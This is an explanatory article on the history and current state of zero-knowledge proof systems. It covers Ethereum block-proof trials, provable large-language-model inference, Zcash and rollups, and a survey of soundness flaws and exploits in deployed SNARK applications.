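Parallel hardware matters most when a proof has a deadline. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and the computers that validate it normally rerun every transaction. In October 2026 Tau Lepton, a research engineer at the Ethereum Foundation, was testing whether proofs could arrive in time to replace that rerunning. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports that Lepton used OpenVM on Sepolia, a test network, with 16 RTX 5090 graphics cards. Eight cards served each of two clients, the programs that run Ethereum's transactions.

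Eight cards working together took six to seven seconds per proof, comfortably within the deadline. That is roughly 50 seconds of work for a single card, so one card alone would miss it. The trial had produced more than 36,000 proofs. It measured delay but not overhead, and calculating overhead would also require the time an ordinary computer needs to run the same block. Lepton advised validators to keep running their ordinary software and not to rely on the proofs yet.

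Some of the latest development work aims to protect proofs against quantum computers. Srinath Setty, whose 2011 paper with Blumberg and Walfish reduced the work needed to prove matrix multiplication, introduced a new Microsoft system in *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar* (2026). Magnetar supports standard programming languages and uses cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Microsoft reports "major speed gains" in its summary but gives no number, so they can't be compared with Jolt's. In November 2026 the blockchain company LayerZero announced a hash-based prover for Jolt Pro, also to protect against quantum computers (Chowdhary, *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro*, 2026).

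### Proving a neural network's output

Verifiable inference means proving that a particular AI model produced a particular output. The computation this requires fell sharply in 2026. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) stated that zero-knowledge proofs "remain infeasible for use for large models". *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposed a lighter method because of the "prohibitive prover overhead" of existing systems. By November, two new systems could each prove the output of a large language model on a single graphics card.

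Anthropic built FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and announced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word). The provider first commits to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that this takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. After that, one H100, a data-centre graphics card, can prove about 110 tokens a second. Checking the proof of a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

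Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running the same model on eight H100s. FlashProve's overhead per card was a factor of about 72 overall and 94 at the heaviest load, probably because ordinary serving becomes more efficient when the cards are busy. The only earlier system to prove output from this model needed 14.3 hours for every 1,000 tokens (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve needs about nine seconds of card time for the same number. A customer would wait longer, because FlashProve reaches this speed by proving 24 requests together, and a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

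The other system is Sable, by Tomer Solberg of MoonMath. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds on one workstation graphics card. Across the models Solberg tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. At public rental prices, the 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Solberg's baseline was his own serving program for a modified version of the model, so comparing his ratios with Anthropic's 72 to 94 does not show which prover is more efficient.

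*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects proving times for several other systems. The table lists three of those systems with FlashProve and Sable. The last column divides the proving time by the number of parameters the model uses for each token, to adjust roughly for model size.

| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token | Milliseconds per token, per billion parameters used |
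|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 card | 0.39 | 30 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | Server without graphics cards | 0.34 | 2,800 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 card | 0.019 | 0.6 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 of 400 billion | One H100 card | 0.009 | 0.6 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 card | 0.023 | 0.7 |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in security level, number format and input length. The Attestable figure comes from a vendor's blog post. Even so, the three fastest systems perform similarly after the adjustment for size, which makes it less likely that any one of them depends on an unusually favourable test. DeepProve (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) looks far worse mainly because it ran a tiny model without a graphics card.

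zkLLM dates from 2024, and its adjusted cost was about 40 times Sable's. Some of that gap comes from the hardware, because zkLLM's A100 is about five years older than Sable's card, and some from a difference in what the proofs provide. zkLLM's proofs hide the model's weights and take up less than 200 kilobytes. Sable's proofs do not hide the weights, and the one for 4,096 tokens takes up 135 megabytes.

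Other published times are partly projections. *NanoZK* (2026) estimates the time for a GPT-2-sized model, which has internal vectors of 768 numbers, but its longest complete test of a single block used vectors of 128. Dividing the work among processor cores made NanoZK's prover only 2.66 times as fast, because the cores competed for the same fast memory. The projection for graphics cards assumes that each card has its own fast memory.

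Proving training takes more computing resources than proving inference. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves one step of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, in two to four minutes. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even though the step updates only a small add-on to the model. In their own tests, fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte card but ran on an 80-gigabyte card.

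### Why specialised provers cost less

An overhead of 40 to 95 is roughly a thousand times lower than Jolt's. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and a specialised prover can exploit its structure. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 grids of numbers takes about 69 billion multiplications. A zkVM would have to prove each one as a separate instruction, along with the memory reads that supplied its inputs. But the two grids and their product contain only about 50 million numbers. A specialised prover can do the multiplication in the usual way, then use the sum-check protocol to prove the whole product at once. The extra work grows with the 50 million numbers, not the 69 billion multiplications, so larger grids need less proving work relative to the multiplication itself.

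The other operations in a neural network have less structure to exploit. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, and exponentials are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. Provers therefore commit in advance to a table of correct inputs and outputs, then prove that every pair in the computation appears in the table.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) breaks down the proving time for models with one to two billion parameters. The proofs concerned the models' scores on 512-token inputs that an auditor chose. Proving the main matrix multiplications outside the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, took four to six seconds in total. Softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time. If it takes 60%, a chip that proved softmax ten times faster would make the whole proof only 2.2 times faster. Xia and colleagues describe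 the same pattern in research on specialized hardware, where speeding up one operation moves the bottleneck to another. Only three of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed had results for a machine-learning model, and all three used an older type of image-recognition network.

Number formats add further work. AI chips get much of their speed from arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proof systems use exact arithmetic in fields whose elements are 31 to 256 bits wide. Floating-point results can also change slightly with the order of additions, and if that alters one token, every later token may change too. Solberg and Anthropic both avoided this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

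The replacement loses some accuracy, which the overhead figures do not include. In Solberg's test on Wikipedia text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the original in its most likely next token at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. The effect on answer quality seems smaller. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

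### What a proof of inference establishes

A valid proof shows that the model the provider committed to produced this output from this input. A customer could use it to detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, and an outside evaluator could confirm that the provider is serving the model it submitted for testing. Constantin adds that regulators could check whether a provider's chips were running approved models.

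The existing systems prove somewhat less than this. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Language models often choose at random among likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check that choice. It also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Sable's proofs cover every token, the random choices and the rule for when to stop, but they reveal information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

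Even a complete proof would not show that the answer is true or safe. If a model is trained to give dangerous advice, every piece of that advice can still have a valid proof. General-purpose provers have a similar limit, because a zkVM proves the execution of the compiled program. *Proving the Wrong Program* warns that a compiler bug can result in a valid proof for a program that the programmer never wrote.

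## Where proof systems have been deployed since 1985

Companies built zero-knowledge proofs into products long before anyone could prove the execution of a whole program. The first such products proved only that a plastic card held a secret number. In *A Practical Zero-Knowledge Protocol Fitted to Security Microprocessor*, Guillou and Quisquater trace this use directly to the 1985 theory of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and call Fiat and Shamir's 1986 scheme "a first practical solution" for checking identity. Shamir and Fiat showed early commercial interest by patenting the scheme, under the title *Method, apparatus and article for identification and signature*, through Yeda, the company that licenses inventions from Israel's Weizmann Institute.

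### Pay-TV cards

In the Fiat–Shamir scheme, each card holds a secret number S. Its public number V is the square of S modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes. With N = 77 and S = 10, for example, V is 23. In each round, the card picks a new random number R, say 5, and sends its square, X = 25. The verifier replies with a random bit. If the bit is 0, the card sends R, and the verifier checks that its square is X. If the bit is 1, the card sends R × S = 50, and the verifier checks that 50² equals X × V (both are 36 modulo 77). A card without S can prepare for either bit but not both, so it fails half the time. A real card must never use the same R twice, because a verifier with both answers could divide them to find S (50 ÷ 5 = 10).

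Zero-knowledge protocols appealed to card makers mainly because they needed little computation. *Zero Knowledge Protocols and Small Systems* (Aronsson, 1995) reports the usual claim that they needed between a tenth and a hundredth of the computing power of ordinary public-key methods. That mattered on cards with only tens or hundreds of bytes of working memory.

News Datacom introduced VideoCrypt in 1989, and Sky used it to scramble satellite television in Britain. Each subscriber's decoder took a smart card that calculated the numbers needed to unscramble the picture. *System for controlling access to broadcast transmissions* (Cohen and Hashkes, 1994) describes identical decoders that contain no secret keys. A zero-knowledge test suits this design because the decoder can check a card using only public numbers, so a pirate who takes the decoder apart finds no key to copy.

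It is less clear whether the test ever stopped a pirate. Kuhn, in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, describes the Fiat–Shamir messages that passed between card and decoder, but adds that the first generation of decoders did not reject cards that failed. The decoder also had no memory for detecting a repeated X, so a pirate card that had obtained one X and both correct answers could replay them indefinitely. Other evidence suggests the test was used even less. Kuhn (1996), in *Some technical details about Videocrypt*, wrote only that the three commands were "perhaps" for Fiat–Shamir identification, and that some of the decoder's lesser-known commands were never used at the time. He also describes clone cards, which pirates began making after the secret formula for unscrambling leaked in early 1993. Decoders accepted these clones, even though they contained almost nothing but the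 formula and so could not have passed a Fiat–Shamir test.

The American satellite service DirecTV bought its access control from the same supplier. *Re: Fiat Shamir Zero Knowledge Test* (1995), a mailing-list reply, discusses the test in DirecTV's cards, though the writer based much of the description on the European system. A zero-knowledge proof could therefore have appeared in a mass-market product no earlier than 1989, four years after the first theorem. Businesses began to depend on such proofs later, but the date is uncertain.

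### Signatures and security chips

Claus Schnorr published a similar identification scheme in 1989, using a different hard problem. As Aronsson explains, such schemes become digital signatures if a hash function replaces the verifier. Schnorr held a patent until 2008, which discouraged others from using his version. Since then, a variant called EdDSA has become common in software that secures internet connections, and Bitcoin added Schnorr signatures in November 2021. These signatures are probably the most widely used descendants of zero-knowledge identification, although they are meant to authenticate a message to anyone who reads it, while a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the verifier who took part.

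Anonymous attestation came closer to the original idea. A security chip in a computer proves that it is genuine and from an approved maker without revealing which chip it is, so websites cannot use it to track the computer's owner. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, adopted such a scheme for its chips in the early 2000s. Computer makers then shipped the chips in large numbers, but shipments are weak evidence of how many people relied on the scheme, because a function built into a chip may go unused.

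These uses share their definitions of soundness and zero knowledge with later proof systems, so they belong to the same theory. But each proves one fixed algebraic relation, and the verifier saves no work by accepting the proof. They also didn't need the methods for turning programs into circuits and polynomials. It therefore seems fair to report two lags from 1985. It took about four years for a product to contain a narrow zero-knowledge proof, and 31 years for a system built on general-purpose ones to be available to the public.

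### Zcash

Bitcoin's ledger is public, so anyone who knows a person's address can see every payment to and from it, including the amounts. Cryptographers proposed using SNARKs to make payments private almost as soon as working SNARKs existed. In November 2013, six months after Pinocchio was published, Bryan Parno and three colleagues proposed Pinocchio Coin, which used Pinocchio to rebuild an earlier privacy scheme called Zerocoin. In 2014, Eli Ben-Sasson, one of the designers of TinyRAM, and his colleagues proposed Zerocash, the design that became Zcash.

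In Zerocash, each coin appears on the ledger only as a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. To spend a coin, the owner publishes its serial number, a new commitment for the recipient, and a SNARK. The SNARK proves that some commitment on the ledger contains a coin with that serial number, that the spender holds its key, and that the amounts going in and out match. It does not reveal which commitment contains the coin. The network rejects any payment whose serial number has appeared before, so no one can spend a coin twice. The commitments form a Merkle tree, so even with a billion coins the proof needs to cover only about 30 hashes to connect one coin to the root, and every payment uses the same fairly small circuit.

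In Zcash, as in Pinocchio, anyone who knew the secret point behind the public key could forge proofs, and so create money unnoticed. Zcash therefore split the secret among six people in different places, in a procedure called the setup ceremony. Pruden and Matlala, writing for the standards group ZKProof, explain that each participant in such a ceremony receives a disguised value, multiplies it by a secret number and passes it on. If three participants choose 3, 5 and 7, the secret point is 105, but none of them sees it. Recovering it would take all three numbers, so the system is safe if at least one participant destroys hers.

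One of the six was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer and a public critic of the project. In CoinDesk's *With Zcash Launch, Blockchain Enters the Age of Anonymity*, Todd said he would "be surprised" if anyone had attacked the ceremony, but warned that some future upgrades would need another one. Other critics thought six participants were too few for a system that was supposed to require no trust. A method published in 2017 let people join without being selected in advance, and Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of payments, later collected 1,114 contributions through web browsers. Newer proof systems such as STARKs need no ceremony, though Pruden and Matlala note that their proofs are larger.

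Zcash launched on 28 October 2016. Pruden and Matlala call it the first real-life deployment of a SNARK. The network could check a payment even when the sender, recipient and amount were hidden from it, but hiding them was optional, as Hackett (2016) reported the next day in *Meet the Latest Hyped Cryptocurrency*. Hackett thought the strongest legitimate reason to hide them was that coins without a visible history are all worth the same, because nobody can refuse a coin over its past use.

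The people who paid for the work had other motives too. A for-profit company ran Zcash, and a large share of the early coins went to the developers. CoinDesk, whose parent company owned a stake in Zcash, quoted the investor Alan Fairless, who expected businesses to value a way of taking payments without storing sensitive customer data. Zooko Wilcox, the chief executive, hoped that people would use the coins for real payments, but a futures market formed before any coins existed. Some of the early demand came from people who wanted a promising investment, regardless of the cryptography.

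Walfish and Blumberg wrote in 2015 that no verifiable computation system was "practical enough for its inventors to raise venture capital for a startup". They cited Pinocchio Coin and Zerocash, but described anonymous Bitcoin transactions as a "speculative application". They expected real applications within a few years, which was about right, and their main mistake was about where the first one would appear.

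Walfish and Blumberg were mainly interested in cloud computing, where the alternative to a proof is simply running the job again. In a Zcash payment, the network cannot rerun the sender's check, because it would need the secrets that the payment is meant to hide. Walfish and Blumberg had allowed for cases like this, noting that a verifier need not save any work if the data are private. In *A wishlist for verifiable computation*, a talk from about the same time, Walfish named Zerocash as an application where the prover's overhead might be tolerable. The systems he surveyed could handle at most about 10 million gates, which was enough for a payment, though he wanted provers a thousand times faster.

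### Rollups

Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments and runs programs. Because every validator reruns every transaction, its capacity depends on what a fairly ordinary machine can handle. A rollup is a separate network that takes over some of this work. Its operator collects a batch of transactions, executes them on its own machines, and posts the resulting balances to Ethereum with a proof that it followed the rules. A program on Ethereum checks the proof and records the new balances. If checking a proof costs $20 and the batch contains 2,000 payments, the check costs one cent per payment.

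In *Ethereum in 30 minutes*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin compares rollups and similar "layer 2" networks to graphics processors attached to a slower but dependable main computer. He adds that some of these networks use "optimistic" systems instead of validity proofs. Optimistic systems accept the operator's results unless somebody shows an error within a set period, usually about a week, so users may have to wait that long to withdraw their money. Validity proofs remove the wait. Many "zero-knowledge" rollups publish their transactions and use the proofs only to show that the results are correct, not for secrecy.

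The first rollups with validity proofs opened around 2020 and handled mostly payments and trading. In March 2023, zkSync Era and Polygon zkEVM opened to general programs. Rollups therefore began proving batches of simple transactions about four years after Zcash, and began proving the kinds of program that Ethereum runs more than six years after it. The shift from optimistic systems was still going on in October 2026, judging by the title of an explainer by Maldonado (2026), *¿Qué son las ZK Proofs y por qué las Layer2 migran* ("What ZK proofs are and why layer-2 networks are migrating").

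A rollup operator is much like the untrusted Solver that Babai and colleagues described in 1991. The operator's customers pay for the proofs through transaction fees.

### Proofs of age on phones

A website that must keep children out usually asks for an identity document, which reveals a visitor's name, address and exact date of birth. With a digital document signed by a government, the visitor's phone can instead prove that the date of birth is at least 18 years ago without revealing anything else. The proof must also show that the government's signature is valid, because otherwise the visitor could invent a date.

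Google announced in April 2025 that it was adding such proofs to Google Wallet, and published the code that July. Apps and websites want these proofs because more laws now require age checks, and holding copies of people's documents is a liability. The proofs were hard to build because existing documents use standard signatures and hashes, which are awkward to express as circuits. Google's design uses the sum-check protocol, which seemed impractical for provers in 1990 and reached ordinary phones 35 years later.

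These proofs resemble the identification schemes of the 1980s more than Zcash does, since they show that a person holds a valid credential. Like those schemes, they don't verify who is presenting the credential, so a teenager who borrows a parent's unlocked phone could pass unless the wallet also checks who is using it.

### Ethereum's plan to check blocks by proof

The Ethereum Foundation wants to extend the method from rollups to the main network. Someone with powerful hardware would execute each block and prove the result, and validators would check the proof without rerunning the transactions. Ethereum could then process more in each block without forcing every validator to buy a faster computer.

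This was still an experiment in November 2026. Tau Lepton's trial on the Sepolia test network was producing proofs in time for the next block, but validators still executed every transaction themselves. Lepton told them to ignore the proofs when choosing which version of the chain to follow and voting on blocks, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Says AI Could Speed Upgrade Work* (2026). A wrong proof in the trial should therefore have no effect on the network.

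Buterin's longer plan depends heavily on proofs. The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026) cites an essay of his saying that the network upgrade due in 2027 is probably the last "normal" one. After that, he expects recursive STARKs to take over much of the design. (A recursive proof shows that other proofs are valid, so one proof can replace many.) He projects that the interval between blocks will fall to four to eight seconds by 2030. The proofs in Lepton's trial took six to seven seconds each, which is too slow for a four-second interval and leaves little to spare in an eight-second one, so provers will have to get faster to keep pace with the plan.

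Validators may also have to produce proofs themselves. In July 2026 Buterin proposed that each one prove its own balance every day, so that Ethereum could store less information about them. In November he told an interviewer that, by the standards of five years earlier, the whole programme might have taken 20 years without AI. He expects AI to help with the engineering and with proving the code correct. If Ethereum started relying on block proofs in 2030, that would be 14 years after Zcash and 45 years after the first theorem.

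### Cloud computing

Proving the results of cloud computing, the use Walfish and Blumberg had most in mind, has been slower to arrive. No major cloud provider is known to return proofs with customers' ordinary computing jobs as a standard service, probably mainly because the alternatives are much cheaper. A customer who doubts the result of a $100 job can run it again with another provider for about $100 more. Proving the result would cost about $10 million if proving takes 100,000 times as much computing as the job itself, which is roughly the overhead Jolt's developers report. Running the job twice gives weaker evidence than a proof, but few customers would pay that much for the stronger evidence.

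Customers can also rent processors with security hardware that lets them check which software is running. This adds little to the cost, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker. Walfish and Blumberg considered that a reason to prefer proofs, though in practice many customers are willing to trust the maker.

Rollups are so far the clearest case of large-scale outsourced computing with proofs, and they serve a market where thousands of parties need to check the same result. Proving the output of AI models may be the first exception, because the overhead is much lower. FlashProve is still a prototype whose overhead is high for routine use but could be acceptable for occasional checks on a provider.

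### Theory, demand and money

The table puts the main uses in order, with the reason somebody wanted each one.

| First public use | System | What the proof shows | Who checks it | Why someone paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 at the earliest | VideoCrypt | A card knows a secret | The decoder, though early ones ignored failures | To keep out pirate cards |
| Early 2000s | Anonymous attestation | A chip is genuine | A remote service | To avoid tracking the chip's owner |
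| 2016 | Zcash | A hidden payment is valid | The whole network | Financial privacy, and investment |
| About 2020 | Rollups | A batch of transactions was executed correctly | Ethereum | Lower fees and quick withdrawals |
| 2025 | Google Wallet | The holder's document meets an age limit | An app or website | Age checks with less personal data |
| Not yet | Ethereum block proofs | A block was executed correctly | Validators | More capacity |

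The events of 2013 to 2016 give some support to the view that the theory was mostly ready and proof systems had to wait for cryptocurrency. Zcash did not need the thousandfold improvement that Walfish was hoping for. It used a version of Pinocchio, which was originally published as a tool for checking outsourced computation.

But demand can't explain why nothing like Zcash appeared earlier. Bitcoin started in January 2009, and its lack of privacy was well known. The best short general-purpose argument available in 2010 was Groth's, whose prover needed about 10¹² steps for a circuit of a million gates, roughly the scale of a Zcash payment. If each step is a cryptographic operation and a computer performs a million of them a second, proving one payment would take more than 11 days. The same crude estimate gives less than seven minutes with the 2012 encoding of Gennaro and colleagues. So before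 2012, even a buyer with plenty of money would have had to wait for a better protocol.

Cryptocurrency money also came too late to pay for the decisive theory, which universities and corporate research laboratories developed from 2007 to 2013. Much of that work was about checking computations done in the cloud. The new money shortened the stages that followed. A currency's developers can be paid in its coins, as Zcash's were, without first finding a customer who understands the product. Investors in blockchains later backed much of the work on faster provers, including Jolt. Some of that expertise has since moved to other fields. StarkWare, which became known for rollups, helped Anthropic build FlashProve.

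Program obfuscation, another cryptographic tool, shows that money is not enough without a feasible protocol. It would let anyone run a program without learning how it works. Blockchain developers already want it and have the money to pay for it, and Buterin considers it the most powerful tool that cryptographers have yet to make practical. Researchers have spent about 20 years on it and now know how to achieve a form of it under reasonable assumptions. But Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography* reports that, with cautious settings, some schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. Buterin compares obfuscation today to SNARKs around 2010.

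## Flaws found in deployed proof systems

Zcash began accepting SNARKs in October 2016, but for the next two years its proofs were not sound. A mistake in the setup would have let anyone who understood it create unlimited coins. People may therefore rely on a proof system years before it is safe.

The mistake came from a design that Eli Ben-Sasson and three colleagues published in 2014, a variant of Pinocchio whose proofs took less time to check. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2024) that the 2014 paper did not include a full security proof and instead referred readers to Pinocchio's, because the two designs were so similar. But the new setup procedure produced extra values that neither the verifier nor an honest prover needed. A cheating prover could use them to turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another, according to the official vulnerability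 record, OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019).

An earlier warning came in May 2015, 17 months before the launch, when Bryan Parno of the Pinocchio team reported a bug in libsnark, the software library that Ben-Sasson's group had written. Wilcox-O'Hearn, Chiesa and colleagues responded publicly in *A Bug in libsnark* (2015), but the extra values went unnoticed for almost three more years.

Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, spotted the error on 1 March 2018 while preparing a conference talk. *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019) reports that only four people knew about it for the next eight months. The extra values were in the public transcript of the setup ceremony, so the company took the transcript offline. According to Sophos (2019), it said someone had deleted the transcript by accident. The fix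 took effect on 28 October 2018 as part of a planned upgrade. Two other affected currencies received a warning in November, and the public found out on 5 February 2019. At least one smaller currency apparently still had the flaw that day.

### Why nobody could rule out counterfeiting

Zcash's private payments hide the amounts, so a counterfeit coin looks the same as a real one. The public ledger shows only how many coins enter and leave the hidden pool. Suppose honest owners have deposited 1,000 coins and a counterfeiter creates another 200 inside the pool. If she withdraws 200, the ledger shows 1,000 coins in and 200 out, which looks normal. The ledger would reveal the fraud only if the honest owners also tried to withdraw all their coins.

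The company watched the pool's total and looked for unusual transfers, but found none. It also argued that very few people understood the cryptography well enough to exploit the error. But Hackett reports that the company conceded it could not be certain.

The same problem turned up again in 2026 in Orchard, a newer pool that Zcash had opened in May 2022. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) explains that Orchard's circuit lacked a constraint on one part of a calculation, which would have allowed unlimited, undetectable counterfeiting. Taylor Hornby, a security engineer the developers had hired to look for such flaws, found it on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before. The network suspended Orchard payments within days and installed a corrected circuit on 3 June.

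Wilcox and colleagues think earlier misuse was unlikely because the flaw had escaped years of scrutiny by leading cryptographers and Hornby had unusually good tools. Both are reasons to think few people could have found the flaw, but neither is evidence from the ledger. Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, wrote that there was "no way of knowing" whether anyone had used the flaw.

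The developers' remedy may eventually provide some evidence. On 28 July 2026 Zcash opened a replacement pool, Ironwood, and limited Orchard to withdrawals. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) describes a "turnstile" that caps the number of coins that can leave the old pool. The cap protects the total supply, but it cannot separate counterfeit coins from real ones. If counterfeit coins left first, the last honest owners could not withdraw. Orchard held about 3.66 million coins at the time of the upgrade, worth roughly $1.7 billion according to Galaxy, and their owners can leave them there indefinitely.

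For about 73 of the 115 months between Zcash's launch and June 2026, its main private pool had one of two flaws that would have allowed counterfeiting, so the proofs did not provide the guarantee that users thought they had. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited either flaw, so users may have lost nothing directly, although the coin's price fell by more than half after the 2026 disclosure.

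### A study of 141 vulnerabilities

Zcash's problems were not unusual. Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024 in systems that use SNARKs. Of these, 101 came from the 107 security audits they read, 16 from public disclosures, and 24 from the bug trackers of popular projects. They classified each flaw by where it occurred and which guarantee it broke.

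| Part of the system | What it does | Flaws | Flaws that broke soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Sets out the equations a valid computation must satisfy | 99 | 94 |
| Backend | Runs the setup, the prover and the verifier | 23 | 17 |
| Integration | Connects the proof to the rest of the application | 13 | 11 |
| Frontend | Compiles the programmer's code into equations | 6 | 2 |
| Total | | 141 | 124 |

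88% of the flaws could have made a verifier accept a false statement. Another 14 broke completeness, which usually means the system rejected valid proofs or stopped working, and three leaked private data.

Of the 99 circuit flaws, 95 came from missing or inadequate constraints. A programmer who writes a circuit has to calculate each value and write an equation that forces the prover to use the right one. If a circuit splits a number into bits and the programmer forgets the equation requiring one of the bits to be 0 or 1, a dishonest prover could supply a 7. The circuit will still work in every ordinary test, because an honest prover always supplies a 0 or a 1. Chaliasos and colleagues note that fuzzing, which tests software with many varied inputs, often misses soundness errors for this reason.

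The 88% figure probably overstates how much more common soundness errors are than other kinds. The count includes only critical and high-impact findings from the audits, which favours errors that could let someone steal money. Completeness errors also tend to show up in normal use, so developers may fix them without an auditor's help. Many of the flaws had no demonstrated attack, and auditors probably caught some of them before launch.

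The sample also leaves out private audits, unaudited projects, and undiscovered flaws. It is not representative of deployed systems, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of them are unsound. The researchers also excluded setup ceremonies run by several participants, and two years later an unfinished setup led to the first publicly known attack on a live SNARK application.

### The first losses

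Veil Cash was a small privacy service whose users deposited cryptocurrency and later withdrew it with a proof that they had made a deposit. Around 20 February 2026, someone withdrew 2.9 ether, worth a little over $5,000, without having deposited anything. A few days later, FoomCash, a lottery service, lost most of its funds through the same flaw. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces both cases to a skipped step in the setup, not to a fault in the circuits or the underlying theorem. The developers had left a placeholder value in the verification key, so the verifier accepted false proofs.

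Published accounts disagree about how much FoomCash lost and whether it was a theft. zkSecurity puts the amount at about $1.4 million and says friendly hackers took the money to protect it. One of them worked for zkSecurity, so the firm had inside knowledge but also a stake in how people saw the episode. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) gives at least $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base, a related network. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) puts the total at $2.26 million and says whoever drained the Base side kept about $320,000 under a bounty FoomCash had advertised. zkSecurity's figure seems the best available because its staff examined the contracts directly, but any valuation of a thinly traded token is approximate.

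The person who drained Veil Cash later returned the money, so neither case was a straightforward theft. Rekt's anonymously written *Default Settings* also describes an earlier rescue, in which the developers of Tornado Cash found a missing constraint in 2019 and exploited it in their own service before anyone else could. The 2026 cases are still the first publicly known in which outsiders took money from a live service by exploiting a broken proof check, more than nine years after Zcash launched.

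That long gap could suggest the systems were safer than their flaws imply, but zkSecurity's auditors often find quite simple bugs and wonder whether the field has just been lucky. Attacks on private currencies may also have gone unnoticed.

### What auditors missed

Veil Cash had commissioned an audit, but the faulty verifier was outside its scope. zkSecurity says this is common, because clients often do not share their deployment code. After the attacks, its staff said they would insist on seeing it in future.

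Dusk, a currency with private payments, had been more careful. Auditors reviewed its proof software in 2023 and other parts of the system in 2024. But in February 2026, two researchers at the security firm OtterSec found that the verifier used four values from the prover without checking them. Sheoran and Wik's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK*, published in April, reports that a false proof could have created coins from nothing in a currency then worth about $60 million. Dusk's developers fixed the code within a day of the report.

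Sheoran and Wik think reviewers missed the flaw because they were thinking of the textbook protocol, in which the four values describe the circuit and the prover does not control them. Dusk had changed the protocol so that the prover supplied these values, but had not added the check this required. The theorem for the original protocol was correct, but it did not apply to Dusk's version.

A similar gap between papers and code affected six zkVMs, including Jolt and Nexus. Fiat and Shamir's technique is safe only if the hash that replaces the verifier's questions covers everything the prover could change. OtterSec (2026) disclosed in March that each system had left something out of the hash, which made it possible to prove false statements. Rekt reports that each repair took one or two lines of code, and that most of the systems held no customers' money at the time.

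The mistake was already well known. Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) called such errors "incredibly pervasive" and traced one to a mistake in an academic paper. Papers usually describe the interactive version of a protocol and leave programmers to work out what the hash should cover.

### When the assumptions weaken

Correct software can also become unsafe if someone disproves a mathematical assumption behind it. STARKs and several other fast provers encode data as a long table, and the verifier checks random entries. Suppose the table is four times as long as the data. Under a widely used conjecture, a cheating prover would pass each check with a probability of about 1/4, so 64 checks would reduce its chance of passing them all to one in 2¹²⁸. The proven upper bound was about 1/2 per check, which would require 128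 checks for the same security.

In 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved the strongest form of this conjecture and proposed a slightly weaker one to replace it. Their result was not an attack on any deployed system, but developers who had relied on the original conjecture could no longer use it to justify their security level. They could adopt the new conjecture or add checks, which makes proofs longer.

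Proof systems based on elliptic curves depend on different assumptions. These include Groth16, which Veil Cash and FoomCash used.

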